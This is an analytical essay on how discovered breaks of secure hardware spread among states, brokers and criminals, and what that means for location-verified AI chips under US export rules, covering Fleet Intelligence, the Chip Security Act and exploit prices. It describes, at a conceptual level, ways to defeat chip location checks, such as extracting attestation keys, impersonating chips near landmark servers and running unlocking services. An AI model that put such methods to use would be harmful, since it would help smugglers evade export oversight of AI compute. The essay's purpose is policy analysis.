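# How discovered breaks of secure hardware spread among states and criminals, and what that means for governed AI chips

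## Governed chips, and the two costs of breaking them

Makers of phones, game consoles and bank cards build in hardware protections that have to hold even against the owner. Sooner or later someone finds a working way round one of these protections, which is called a break. The first break of a good protection can take a team of specialists months or years, but it usually produces a piece of knowledge or a small tool that other people can use too. The finders may sell it, hand it to an allied government, lose it to a thief or publish it. Police forces, spies and console makers have dealt with this for decades. It now matters for export policy as well, because the United States is moving to require a way to check where its most powerful AI chips are after they leave the country, and China, whose purchases the policy restricts, has its own skilled teams for finding breaks.

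### Checking where a chip is

A governed chip is an AI chip with a built-in mechanism that reports its location or use, or restricts its use. The AI chips discussed here are the large graphics processors (GPUs) used in data centres to train and run AI models, most of which come from the American company Nvidia. The US government has restricted their export to China since October 2022, but smugglers still bring some in. *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Mulligan, 2025) cites an estimate by the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, that about 100,000 controlled GPUs were smuggled into China in 2024. Depending on the assumptions, the figure ranges from tens of thousands to a million.

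Smugglers usually use a shell company in Malaysia or another permitted country, which imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears, as Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export rules, has few people to chase such companies and no reliable way to follow a chip after its first export.

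Hence the idea of checking the chip itself, over the network. In the best-known scheme a trusted computer at a known place, a landmark server, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its attestation key, a secret that sits inside the chip, and sends the signed reply back. Such a signed statement of a chip's identity and state is an attestation. The signature proves that this particular chip replied, and the fresh number proves that it replied just now, since nobody could have recorded the answer beforehand. The server then looks at its clock. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and nothing travels faster, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds for the round trip must come from a chip no more than 150 × *t* kilometres away. If a server in Singapore has its answer within ten milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and cannot be in Shanghai,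 which is some 3,800 kilometres off. (Light in glass fibre is slower by about a third, so the true distance is probably under 1,000.)

A slow router, a roundabout cable or a busy chip lengthens the delay and so enlarges the area where the chip could be, but nothing can make the chip seem closer to the landmark than it is. An owner who deliberately holds back the reply can therefore only make the chip's position less certain. Mulligan points out that a chip whose possible location suddenly covered half the globe would itself attract an inspector. Satellite positioning offers no such guarantee, because its signals are easy to fake. They also often fail to get through the walls of a data centre.

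Some critics think the checks are much weaker than this. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a 2025 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports their objection that a state that controls its own networks could fool the checks with proxies, private networks or artificial delays. This is a fair objection to a system that estimates a position from typical internet delays, but it has little force against the upper limit on distance, because all of these methods add time.

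Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the location check is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell one country from another, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. The check also doesn't show who is renting the chip, so a GPU in Singapore could be in use by an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

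The location check depends on the attestation key staying inside its chip. Anyone who extracts the key can have a computer near the landmark sign as the chip and answer promptly while the chip itself runs in another country. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Mulligan that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the silicon itself, where it is very small and difficult to remove. Removing it would take highly specialised tools, which is a serious obstacle for a smuggler but less of one for a state.

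### What exists at the end of 2026

Nvidia already has a tool of this sort, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as a service for data-centre operators. The software is free and open source. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, the company pitched it to customers as a way to see all their GPUs at once, monitor their health and verify their integrity cryptographically. An optional feature estimated location from how long messages took to reach Nvidia's servers and return, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*.

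On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it will require "non-US Neocloud providers" to use Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. By Nvidia's count, the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites in person. The announcement came two weeks after the Commerce Department issued rules against remote use of restricted chips through data centres in third countries, and three days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in the Senate.

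Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no starting date, no list of chip models and no account of what happens to a provider that declines. It also reported that Nvidia supports attestation in the tool only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. That limit may come more from software than from the chips themselves, since researchers have already demonstrated delay-based checking on the older H100, using ordinary rented cloud servers as landmarks.

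Fleet Intelligence reports on chips but does not restrict them. It runs on the owner's machines, and a chip without it computes just as well. A smuggler who buys through a shell company therefore doesn't need a break today and can leave the software uninstalled. A missing report is also poor evidence of smuggling, because some data centres have no outside connection and large operators seldom run all their chips at once. CSIS raises both points against the whole approach. A break becomes worth paying for only when a missing or wrong report would make the owner lose something, such as further supplies, a licence or the use of the chip.

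Congress may soon attach such a cost. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the original bill gave exporters 180 days after enactment to put location verification on advanced chips. It also ordered a study of stronger measures, including tamper protection and deliberate slowing of misused chips, which the government could have made compulsory within two years. The looser version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows a year, and its "chip security mechanism" may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post whose author disclaims legal expertise, interprets the bill as letting the Commerce Department choose from about four options, including periodic on-site audits and timed signals. On that reading, the act could take full effect without a location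 check in any chip.

Whether the checks are practicable has been disputed, at least in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that Nvidia's representatives reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. CSIS estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and that 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is little for Nvidia. The company's stated objections to kill switches and backdoors concern security and customers' trust.

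In November 2026 the act was one of three chip bills that lawmakers were considering adding to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the plan needed. As of 4 December the act was not yet law, and the negotiators had not released the final text. Foster wants to go further in the new year by requiring an advanced GPU to present a licence before it can connect at all. A chip under that rule would be governed in the strict sense, and its owner would have a strong reason to look for a break.

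The drafters have given less thought to that possibility than to smuggling. CSIS noted that the 2025 draft did not specify how anyone would verify a chip's location once an attacker had compromised its protected part, or what would follow if an owner faked the signals.

### Two costs

Suppose a locksmith spends three months taking apart fifty padlocks of a popular model and finds that a strip of metal cut to a certain shape opens every one. His time and the ruined padlocks cost, say, $30,000. This is his identification cost, the cost of finding a break and making it work for the first time. The strip costs a dollar and opens the next padlock in seconds. That dollar is his exploitation cost, the cost of applying a known break to each further device.

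If *I* is the identification cost and *E* the exploitation cost per padlock, opening *n* padlocks costs *I* + *nE*, or *I*/*n* + *E* each. With *I* at $30,000 and *E* at $1, the locksmith spends $3,001 per padlock to open ten and $2 per padlock to open 30,000. Suppose he spends the same $30,000 researching a different lock, and the only method he finds is to drill each one under a microscope for $200. His cost per padlock then never falls below $200, however many he opens.

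Someone who gets the break from the locksmith pays his price, *A*, instead of *I*, so their total is *A* + *nE*. If he prints the drawing of the strip in a newspaper, *A* is close to zero and every padlock of that model is nearly worthless. If he prints instructions for the drilling, *A* is also close to zero, but each padlock still costs $200 to open. Spreading a break saves the recipient the cost of finding it but doesn't change the exploitation cost, unless someone also finds a cheaper way to apply it.

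For AI chips, the second cost could easily be the larger one. Grunewald told Transformer that smuggled shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. If a break took one expert a day per chip, the smallest shipments would take a few days and the largest more than forty years of full-time work.

If the weakness is in software, the maker may be able to close it with an update, and the finder then has to pay the identification cost again to find another. The maker can correct a flaw in the silicon only in new chips, so it remains in every chip already sold.

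### The forms in which a break travels

Breaks vary greatly in what they give a recipient and what the recipient must still supply. Physical access is easier to get here than in most computer crime, because the person who wants to defeat a governed chip is normally its owner or someone working for the owner. They are more likely to lack skill and equipment.

| What the recipient gets | Skill still needed | Equipment still needed | Physical access to the chip |
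|---|---|---|---|
| Written know-how | High: the recipient must rebuild the break from a description | Often the same laboratory tools that the finder had | Usually, if the weakness is in the hardware |
| Software | Low to run it, high to repair it after an update | An ordinary computer | Often none, but control of the machine that houses the chip |
| A small attachable device | Moderate: fitting it, sometimes soldering | The device, usually one for each chip or server | Yes, for every chip |
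| An extracted key | Moderate: software that answers checks with the key | Ordinary computers | None for the recipient; the extractor needed it |
| A paid unlocking service | None | None | The customer hands over the chip, or remote control of it |

Know-how is the easiest form to pass on and the hardest to use. A paper that describes an attack on a chip may save a competent laboratory a year of work but be useless to a smuggler. Software is the easiest form to use, because the person running it need not understand it. Copies are also free, so a software break can spread from one user to a million. It is also the easiest form to disable with an update.

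Somebody has to build, ship and fit an attachable device, which keeps the exploitation cost above zero but within reach of a repair shop. The designer has already done the skilled work, so the installer needs much less skill than the person who found the break.

A key can be copied as easily as software, but if the maker gave each chip its own key, an extracted key can impersonate only one chip, and the attacker must start again with the next. This protection fails if many chips share a secret, or if the attacker obtains the maker's signing key, which they could use to vouch for any number of chips that never existed.

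The provider of an unlocking service makes a customer's chip work as the customer wishes but does not share the break. The provider can then go on charging, and the chip's maker doesn't see the method, which it would want in order to fix the flaw. A government could run such a service for friendly firms or states without ever disclosing how it worked.

### Four routes, and a second discovery

A break spreads beyond its finder through sale, sharing between governments, leaks or publication. The finder may sell it to a criminal, directly to a government, or to an exploit broker, a firm that buys breaks as working code and resells them, mostly to governments. A state may give an ally the method or let the ally use the result. A break leaks without the holder's consent when an insider takes the tools, a thief copies them, or the victim of an attack captures the attacker's code. A researcher may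 publish a break at a conference, or someone may publish it to embarrass the holder. Publication reaches everyone at once, including the hardware's maker.

These routes overlap. A tool that one government sold to another may leak from the buyer, and a stolen one may end up on a public website. Two parties can also hold the same break because each found the weakness independently, which researchers call rediscovery or a collision. The second finder also bears the identification cost, though perhaps not all of it, because a laboratory that has heard that somebody broke a chip knows there is a weakness to find.

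## Two views of how far a break spreads

Opinions differ on how far a break spreads along these routes. Many security engineers expect a break to reach everyone who wants it soon, whoever finds it first, and Nvidia's public case against built-in controls depends on much the same idea. Some students of espionage and the exploit trade think a break can stay with one or a few holders for years. The difference matters a great deal for export policy. If the first view is right, a governed chip's protection fails everywhere once one capable opponent defeats it. If the second is right, a Chinese state laboratory could defeat the protection without helping a smuggler in Malaysia.

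### A break soon belongs to everyone

Finding a break may take two years and several million dollars, but copying it costs almost nothing, because the result is often a few pages of explanation or a few thousand lines of code. The finder still has the break after selling it and can sell it again, as can the buyer.

Each new holder of a break is also another party that might lose it. Suppose a careful holder has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing a break to a thief, a talkative employee or an opponent who captures the tool. One such holder has a 77 per cent chance of keeping it secret for five years, but the chance that ten such holders all do so is only 8 per cent. The 5 per cent figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. At half a per cent a year, the chance for ten holders would be 78 per cent. But nobody can take back a lost break, so the number of holders can only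 rise over time.

Updates cannot fix a flaw in the silicon, so a break that leaks three years after its discovery may still work on most of the chips it originally affected.

Finally, makers sell the same chip all over the world. Buchanan's Hoover Institution essay *Nobody But Us* contrasts this with the cipher machines of the Second World War. Germany used Enigma and the United States used SIGABA, so the Allies could break Enigma without weakening SIGABA. American troops had orders to destroy their SIGABA machines before the enemy could capture them. Today rival governments use the same operating systems and phones. They also use the same AI chips, and any customer with a licence can buy one to experiment on.

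Nvidia drew on this way of thinking in August 2025. Chinese regulators had just summoned its executives over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, a chip that Washington had recently cleared for sale to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. American legislators were also proposing to require location checks. Nvidia answered both in a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., a former US government cybersecurity official according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

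In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber opposes controls that let someone other than the owner disable a GPU remotely, calling them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Such a control is a single point of failure, since anyone who took it over would command every chip that has it, and those chips run CT scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI models. If the control is in the hardware, the owner cannot remove it, which makes it "a permanent flaw beyond user control". Reber argues that good security comes from several layers of protection, so that no one failure brings down the system. He does not object to optional, user-controlled software for monitoring or remote wiping. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese customers, since by its own account the halt in H20 sales had cost it roughly $8 billion in forecast revenue.

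The post cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 and that let officials decrypt what it encrypted. The argument against Clipper is older and more detailed than Nvidia's version. After the FBI's director and the British prime minister again asked for guaranteed access to encrypted messages, fifteen computer scientists and security experts, many of whom had studied the same question in 1997, responded with *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They argued that any key that opens everyone's messages attracts everyone who wants to read them. An insider may abuse or leak it, and an honest agency may still be careless with it. Engineers would normally keep such a valuable key offline or split it among several people, but the police wanted quick access, which makes both precautions impractical. The added machinery also makes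 the whole system more complex, which creates unintended flaws.

They thought such access risky even if only one agency in the world had it. More than one would have it, because other governments would demand the same, and Britain was already preparing to. They also pointed out that Chinese agents had broken into Google's systems and read its list of surveillance targets.

The analogy with governed chips is imperfect because *Keys under doormats* is about a key that designers create on purpose and must keep accessible, whereas someone who breaks a governed chip has to find a way in first. The closest equivalent to that key is the chip maker's signing key, which is far more valuable to an attacker than the attestation key of a single chip.

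### A break stays scarce long enough to matter

People who expect a break to stay scarce accept that it is easy to copy, but they doubt that its holders want to share it or that a copy is always enough to use it.

Using a break gives the other side a chance to notice it. If a few hundred chips start answering location checks with odd timings, the checker can investigate, and the maker can look for the flaw and perhaps fix it. An ally given the break may use it more carelessly than its finder would. So a holder who wants the break to keep working has a reason to use it sparingly and tell nobody.

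Buyers have the same interest. A government that buys a phone exploit for surveillance wants it to work next year too, and each additional customer makes that less likely. So the government pays extra for exclusivity, a promise that no one else will receive the exploit. A broker who then sold it to someone else would risk losing the business of everyone who heard about it.

A break that requires physical work on each chip does not scale. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund defending the bill, estimates that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, or $36,000 to $50,000 per chip. At those prices, a break that added $500 per chip would barely reduce a smuggler's profit, but one that needed $30,000 of laboratory time per chip and ruined some chips would take most of the profit, even if the instructions were free.

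American signals intelligence has turned part of this reasoning into a doctrine called "nobody but us", or NOBUS. Buchanan notes that the National Security Agency (NSA) sometimes uses the phrase but more often acts on the idea without naming it. The agency must read foreign communications and protect American ones, and both often run on the same products. When it finds a weakness in such a product, it can keep the weakness for its own use or tell the maker. Under NOBUS, it keeps the weaknesses it thinks no other state could exploit. Michael Hayden, a former director, gave the example of an encryption flaw that is useless without "four acres of Cray" supercomputers in the basement.

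Buchanan gives a similar example with a cost estimate. Many encrypted connections begin with a procedure called Diffie-Hellman, and many systems reuse the same large prime number for it. By one estimate, a machine that could crack one such prime a year would cost several hundred million dollars, and the first prime would expose two-thirds of the world's virtual private networks. It is uncertain whether the NSA has built one. The barrier is almost entirely identification cost, however, because once the machine has finished its work on a prime, reading each message takes comparatively little computation. A spy who stole the results would presumably not need the machine.

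Buchanan thinks the NOBUS approach is quickly coming to an end. Rival agencies have become more capable, and the NSA has no sure way to tell what another state can do. The NSA also buys some of its zero-days, weaknesses the maker does not yet know about, and a rival may find or buy the same ones. With governed chips, a Chinese agency rather than the NSA might hold the break and judge whether anybody else could find it.

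### When to use a secret

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, worked out when to use a secret that may lose its value once used. They define a "cyber resource" as any means of exploiting a weakness in a particular target's computers, and a break of secure hardware can be one.

Each year the holder sees the stakes, *s*, which measure how much there is to gain from using the resource now, but knows only the odds of what the stakes will be in later years. In the simplest version, the roll of a fair die sets the stakes at a number from 1 to 6. Persistence, *P*, is the chance that the resource will still work next year if the holder leaves it alone. Stealth, *S*, is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder uses it, and is normally lower. A discount rate, *w*, reflects that a gain next year is worth less than the same gain today.

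The holder's policy is a threshold, *T*: use the resource whenever the stakes are at least *T*, and otherwise wait. Let *G*(*T*) be the average gain on the occasions when they use it, and *V* the total value of a working resource. In a year when they use it they receive *G*(*T*), and with probability *S* still have a resource worth *V* next year. In a year when they wait they receive nothing now and keep the resource with probability *P*. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives

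*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × [*G*(*T*) + *wSV*] + [1 − Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)] × *wPV*

and solving for *V* gives

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *G*(*T*) ÷ [1 − *wP* + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *w*(*P* − *S*)]

Take *w* = 0.9, *P* = 0.8 and *S* = 0.4, so that using the resource halves its chance of surviving the year. With a threshold of 3, the holder acts on four rolls out of six and gains 4.5 on average, so the top of the fraction is 3. The bottom is 1 − 0.72 + (4/6 × 0.36), or 0.52, and the resource is worth 5.77. The same sum for every threshold gives:

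| Threshold | Chance of use each year | Average gain when used | Value of the resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (always use) | 100% | 3.5 | 5.47 |
| 2 | 83% | 4.0 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 67% | 4.5 | 5.77 |
| 4 | 50% | 5.0 | 5.43 |
| 5 | 33% | 5.5 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 17% | 6.0 | 2.94 |

The best policy is to act on any roll of 3 or higher, though acting on 2 or higher is almost as good. Waiting for a 6 is a bad mistake, because the resource is as likely as not to stop working before a 6 comes up.

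Higher persistence favors waiting, because the resource will probably still be usable next year, while higher stealth favors acting sooner, because using the resource is less likely to end its usefulness. Waiting also makes sense when a few occasions matter far more than the rest, which Axelrod and Iliev think is typical of international affairs. If the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 and the other numbers stay the same, the best policy is to wait for a face worth 8 or more.

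Axelrod and Iliev take their example of a secret used too early from trade rather than computing. In 2010 China supplied 97 per cent of the world's exports of rare earths, metals that electronics makers need. It cut off exports while Japan was holding the captain of a Chinese trawler, and Japan released him within three days. Japan, the United States and others then paid for production elsewhere. China could probably have kept its hold on the market for many years, and they think it should have waited for a larger dispute.

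The model gives less support to hoarding breaks of governed chips than it may seem to. When the stakes are the same every year, as they are for a thief with stolen card numbers, the best policy is to use the resource at once and for as long as it works. A smuggler is in much the same position, and a state that simply wants more computing power probably is too, because it wants that power every year. Neither has much reason to save the break for a crisis.

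The holder still has a reason not to share. Axelrod and Iliev consider only one holder, but their figures can be used to estimate how much value a careless partner would take away. With persistence at 0.8, a resource that the holder uses every year is worth 12.5 if its stealth is 0.8 and about 9.5 if its stealth is 0.7. A partner whose use lowered the stealth that much would reduce the resource's value by about a quarter, and the holder would want at least that much in return. The political benefit of sharing with a close ally might well be enough.

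One of the model's conclusions also supports the other side of the argument. If a busy market pays more people to search for weaknesses, others are more likely to find one that a holder already has, so its persistence falls. Holders then use what they have sooner, and each resource sells for less.

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that nobody can measure "stakes" as Axelrod and Iliev define them. They also object that the model treats stakes as independent, like rolls of a die, although a crisis this year makes one next year more likely. Their third objection is that the model leaves out what the holder of a weapon loses when it is discovered, such as the damage to relations with Germany after the reported bugging of its chancellor's phone. This is slightly unfair, because Axelrod and Iliev mention such losses, though they leave them out of their worked figures.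 Paulson and Griffin subtract them explicitly. In their simplest version, where gains and losses are constant or change at a steady rate, the holder should use the weapon immediately or never. A state that depends on American chips might lose its next shipment if its break were discovered, and that could be enough to make "never" the right answer.

### The reply to Nvidia

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that Nvidia is attacking something the bill rules out. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, quotes a clause that bars reading the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) A timed location check needs only a software update. It would use the attestation channels that Nvidia already sells to cloud companies, and it could not slow a chip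 down or reveal what the chip was computing. Clipper, by contrast, put secret algorithms and a government key into new hardware so that the government could read private messages. The group adds that, under the act, companies would hold the location data and tell the government only when they had credible evidence of smuggling or tampering.

The clause was written after the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) was first introduced. The original text has no such clause, and it orders a study of stronger measures, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* reasonably interpreted that phrase to mean slowing chips down or adding a kill switch. Nvidia's post does not name the bill, but its complaint fitted the Senate text.

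By June 2026 the text had changed in the supporters' favour. The version in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Michigan congressman Bill Huizenga offered for the annual defence bill, includes the clause and no longer orders a study of changing what chips can do. It says that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a location check that needs new hardware, or a mechanism that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity.

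That is still weaker than the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's claim that the act "explicitly forbids" such things. The act does not direct the department to require a kill switch, but that does not prohibit one, and the same list preserves the department's other export-control powers. The group also quotes Nvidia as accepting that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but omits the first word of Nvidia's sentence, "optional". A check that the law makes a condition of export is not optional, although Nvidia blurred the distinction in November 2026 when it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds.

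The reply is still right on the main point. A kill switch is dangerous because an attacker who captures it can turn off other people's chips. An attacker who captures a location check can hide a chip, or perhaps make an honest owner look like a smuggler, but cannot stop a hospital's scanner. The new software might contain flaws, like any extra code in a data centre, and the June text orders a study of that risk. Overall, the danger is smaller than the one Reber described, but it would grow if Congress adopted Representative Bill Foster's licensing proposal.

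The reply does not address whether a way round the check would spread. If every smuggler had one, no hospital would suffer, but the check would be worthless. Keeping the check in software makes such spread more likely in one respect. The Foundation for American Innovation supports the bill in *The Chip Security Act* (2025), but concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It still expects them to deter large projects, because a smuggler would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. That is a real obstacle if each chip's key needs separate work in a laboratory, but hardly one if a single program works on any chip.

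### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to five matters of fact.

The two views disagree about what exploit prices mean. Governments pay a great deal for some exploits, and people who expect scarcity take this as proof that few parties have them. But a price depends on the cost of the search, the seller's profit, the premium for exclusivity and how long the buyer expects the exploit to last. A high price may also show only that anyone with enough money can buy one. Comparing the prices of exclusive and non-exclusive sales would help separate these explanations.

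Holders sometimes lose breaks and sometimes share them. The two views differ on how often this happens and on what holders hand over when they share. In the earlier example, the chance that all ten holders keep the secret for five years is either 8 or 78 per cent, depending on a yearly rate of loss that outsiders can only estimate. If a state unlocks an ally's chips as a service, the ally never receives the method and so cannot leak it.

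Publication seems to support the view that a break will spread, because others no longer have to buy the break or find it themselves. But the maker also learns of the flaw. If the flaw is in software, the maker may be able to fix it within weeks for everyone who installs the update, though a smuggler who controls the machine may choose not to. If the flaw is in silicon, anyone with the skill and equipment can use the published method for as long as the chip works.

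Independent discovery limits how long any secret can last. Axelrod and Iliev put persistence close to 1 for flaws in web browsers, because different researchers rarely found the same one. But browsers contain hundreds of flaws, and the part of a chip that guards its attestation key is far smaller than a browser. Several well-funded teams studying that part might find the same weakness sooner, or it might have fewer weaknesses to find.

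The cost of applying a break to each chip may matter more than any of these, because it determines how many chips a single leak could release. The June 2026 text would require the Commerce Department to estimate the cost of defeating the protections "at-scale" and to produce its first estimate within two years of enactment.

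## What exploit brokers' prices say about the cost of finding a break

Exploit prices are nearly the only public figures on how hard a device is to break. People who find breaks seldom disclose what the search cost, and many probably never add it up. Prices sometimes become public through brokers' advertisements, leaked emails and court cases. Estimating the cost of finding a break from an exploit's price takes care, and people have been trying to do it for more than twenty years.

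### Cost to break

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed measuring a system's security by its "cost to break", the least that anyone could expect to spend on finding and exploiting a weakness in it. Schechter wanted to help software buyers tell secure products from insecure ones. Without a measure, he thought, makers got no return on the money they spent on security. Cryptographers already worked out the price of the machinery needed to crack a cipher. The encryption company RSA had gone further and offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break its keys. While the reward went unclaimed, customers could suppose that breaking a key cost more than the reward.

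A purchase sets an upper limit on the cost of breaking a product. If a company pays $10,000 for an exploit against a rival's product, a criminal could have bought it from the same person for the same price, so the rival's product costs at most $10,000 to break. If the company then offers $10,000 for any weakness in its own product and fixes each one reported until no more come in, it can say that its own product costs at least $10,000 to break. Schechter wanted a trusted third party to confirm that the purchases were real.

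The following year Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, turned to what an exploit is worth to the person who uses it. They considered a thief who robs one organisation after another through the same flaw in a widely installed product. Let *g* be the average gain per theft, after allowing for failures and punishment, and *d* the chance that a theft reveals the method and so leads to a fix. The exploit's value *V* is the gain from the next theft plus, if the method survives, the value of all later ones:

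*V* = *g* + (1 − *d*)*V*, so *V* = *g* ÷ *d*

If a thief gains $10,000 each time he uses an exploit, and each use carries a 5 per cent risk of exposure, the exploit is worth $200,000 to him. Doubling the risk halves that value. An organisation with $10,000 to steal is therefore not safe just because a break costs $100,000, since the thief can spread that cost over every other organisation that uses the same product. An attacker can likewise spread the cost of breaking an AI chip that is sold by the hundred thousand.

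Schechter later refined the reward so that it starts low, rises until somebody claims it and then drops back. Ozment's *Bug Auctions* (2004) analysed this scheme as an auction and found several ways to cheat. A tester could collect the reward and then sell the same flaw to criminals for use before the fix came out. Anyone who could get more on the black market would never report the flaw. So the maker can conclude from an unclaimed reward only that nobody willing to sell to the maker can find a flaw for less than the reward.

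The market that developed afterwards would have caused even more problems for Schechter's scheme. *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy*, a 2005 Harvard poster by Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, listed two regular buyers of vulnerability reports, iDefense and the newly arrived TippingPoint. Exploit brokers who supply governments don't want the maker to learn of the flaw, so they pay partly for silence, which has little to do with how hard the flaw was to find.

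### What a price can bound

Suppose a team can spend *c* on an attempt to find an exploit, has a chance *q* of succeeding, and expects to sell a working exploit for *P*. The attempt brings in *qP* on average, so it is worth making only if *qP* is at least *c*, or

*P* ≥ *c* ÷ *q*

The right-hand side is the expected identification cost. A team with a one-in-five chance of success per attempt pays for five attempts, on average, for each success.

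A completed sale puts an upper limit on the expected identification cost but doesn't show how far below that limit the cost lies. Suppose a break sells for $5 million and an attempt to find one has a probability *q* of 0.2 of succeeding. An attempt is then worth $1 million on average, so a sensible team would spend no more than that on it, and the expected identification cost is at most $5 million. If an attempt costs only $300,000, a success costs $1.5 million on average, and the team keeps the remaining $3.5 million.

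Buyers won't pay more for an exploit than it is worth to them. If a spy agency values this one at $20 million, any price between $1.5 million and $20 million leaves both sides better off. The price they agree on depends on how many other teams could supply the exploit and how many other agencies want it. A price of $15 million could therefore mean that the exploit was hard to find or that the buyer was eager to have it.

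An offer that stays open gives a lower bound on the cost of an attempt. If every capable team knows of a serious $5 million offer and nobody comes forward, then at a *q* of 0.2 an attempt probably costs more than $1 million.

In practice both bounds are loose. The ceiling depends on the price the team expected before it began. Once it has spent the money, the team will accept any price that beats its alternatives. A team that spent heavily in the hope of $5 million might have to sell for $1 million, and an outsider who learned of the sale would put the ceiling much too low.

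Resale causes a similar error. If a team sells the same exploit to *m* buyers, the condition becomes *mqP* ≥ *c*, so five sales at $1 million each can cover an expected cost of $5 million, though no buyer has paid more than a fifth of it. A seller who promises exclusivity therefore wants compensation for the sales given up. An anonymous seller in PT Security's *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) asked $17,000 for sole rights to an iPhone exploit, or $900 to $3,000 for a copy. The exploit was quite possibly fake at that price, but a seller who expected several customers might well ask about six to nineteen times as much for sole rights as for a copy.

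Some of the price also covers later work, because buyers expect the seller to repair an exploit when an update breaks it. They often pay in instalments that stop if the product's maker fixes the flaw. Because the trade is secret, nobody can look up the going rate. A buyer who examines an exploit closely learns how it works, and even a detailed description may give the flaw away.

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, say that legal risk and the availability of substitutes also affect price. They do not expect the price of a working exploit chain to fall to the cost of running an AI model, although these models have made parts of the search cheaper.

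### What brokers offer

The best-known prices are offers. In September 2015, Zerodium, a broker founded by Chaouki Bekrar, announced a $1 million prize for a way to take over an iPhone remotely. Fortune (2015) could not say whether the contest was legitimate or a publicity stunt, and the rules let the firm decline any submission "for any/no reason". That November, Zerodium said one team had won but did not name it. Later that month, it published a full price list, which *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods* (Paganini, 2015) described as one of the most comprehensive views yet of the trade.

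The list put an iPhone exploit at up to $500,000. *How to Make $1.5 Million Hacking the iPhone and iPad* (Reisinger, 2016) reports that ten months later the firm tripled the figure to $1.5 million for exploits that gave full access to the device. Apple had released a new version of iOS by then, but finding a break is unlikely to have become three times as expensive in ten months. Customer demand or the firm's wish for more publicity seems a likelier cause of much of the increase.

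| Year | Broker | Highest advertised price for a phone exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000, plus the single prize of $1 million |
| 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million |
| 2018 | Crowdfense | $3 million |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $9 million |
| 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | $20 million |

Crowdfense, based in the United Arab Emirates, began with what Vice's *Startup Offers $3 Million to Anyone Who Can Hack the iPhone* called the highest public price for such exploits. Its 2024 list, as 9to5Mac reported it, offered $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone exploit, up to $5 million for Android, $3 million to $5 million for WhatsApp or iMessage, and up to $3 million for the Chrome browser. The highest offer, $9 million, was for a chain of exploits that could take over a phone by text message without its owner doing anything. The usual explanation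 for the rise is that Apple and Google have made their products harder to break and now fix flaws faster. ForkLog's later review of the brokers gives the same top prices for iPhones and Android and puts complex chains at close to $10 million.

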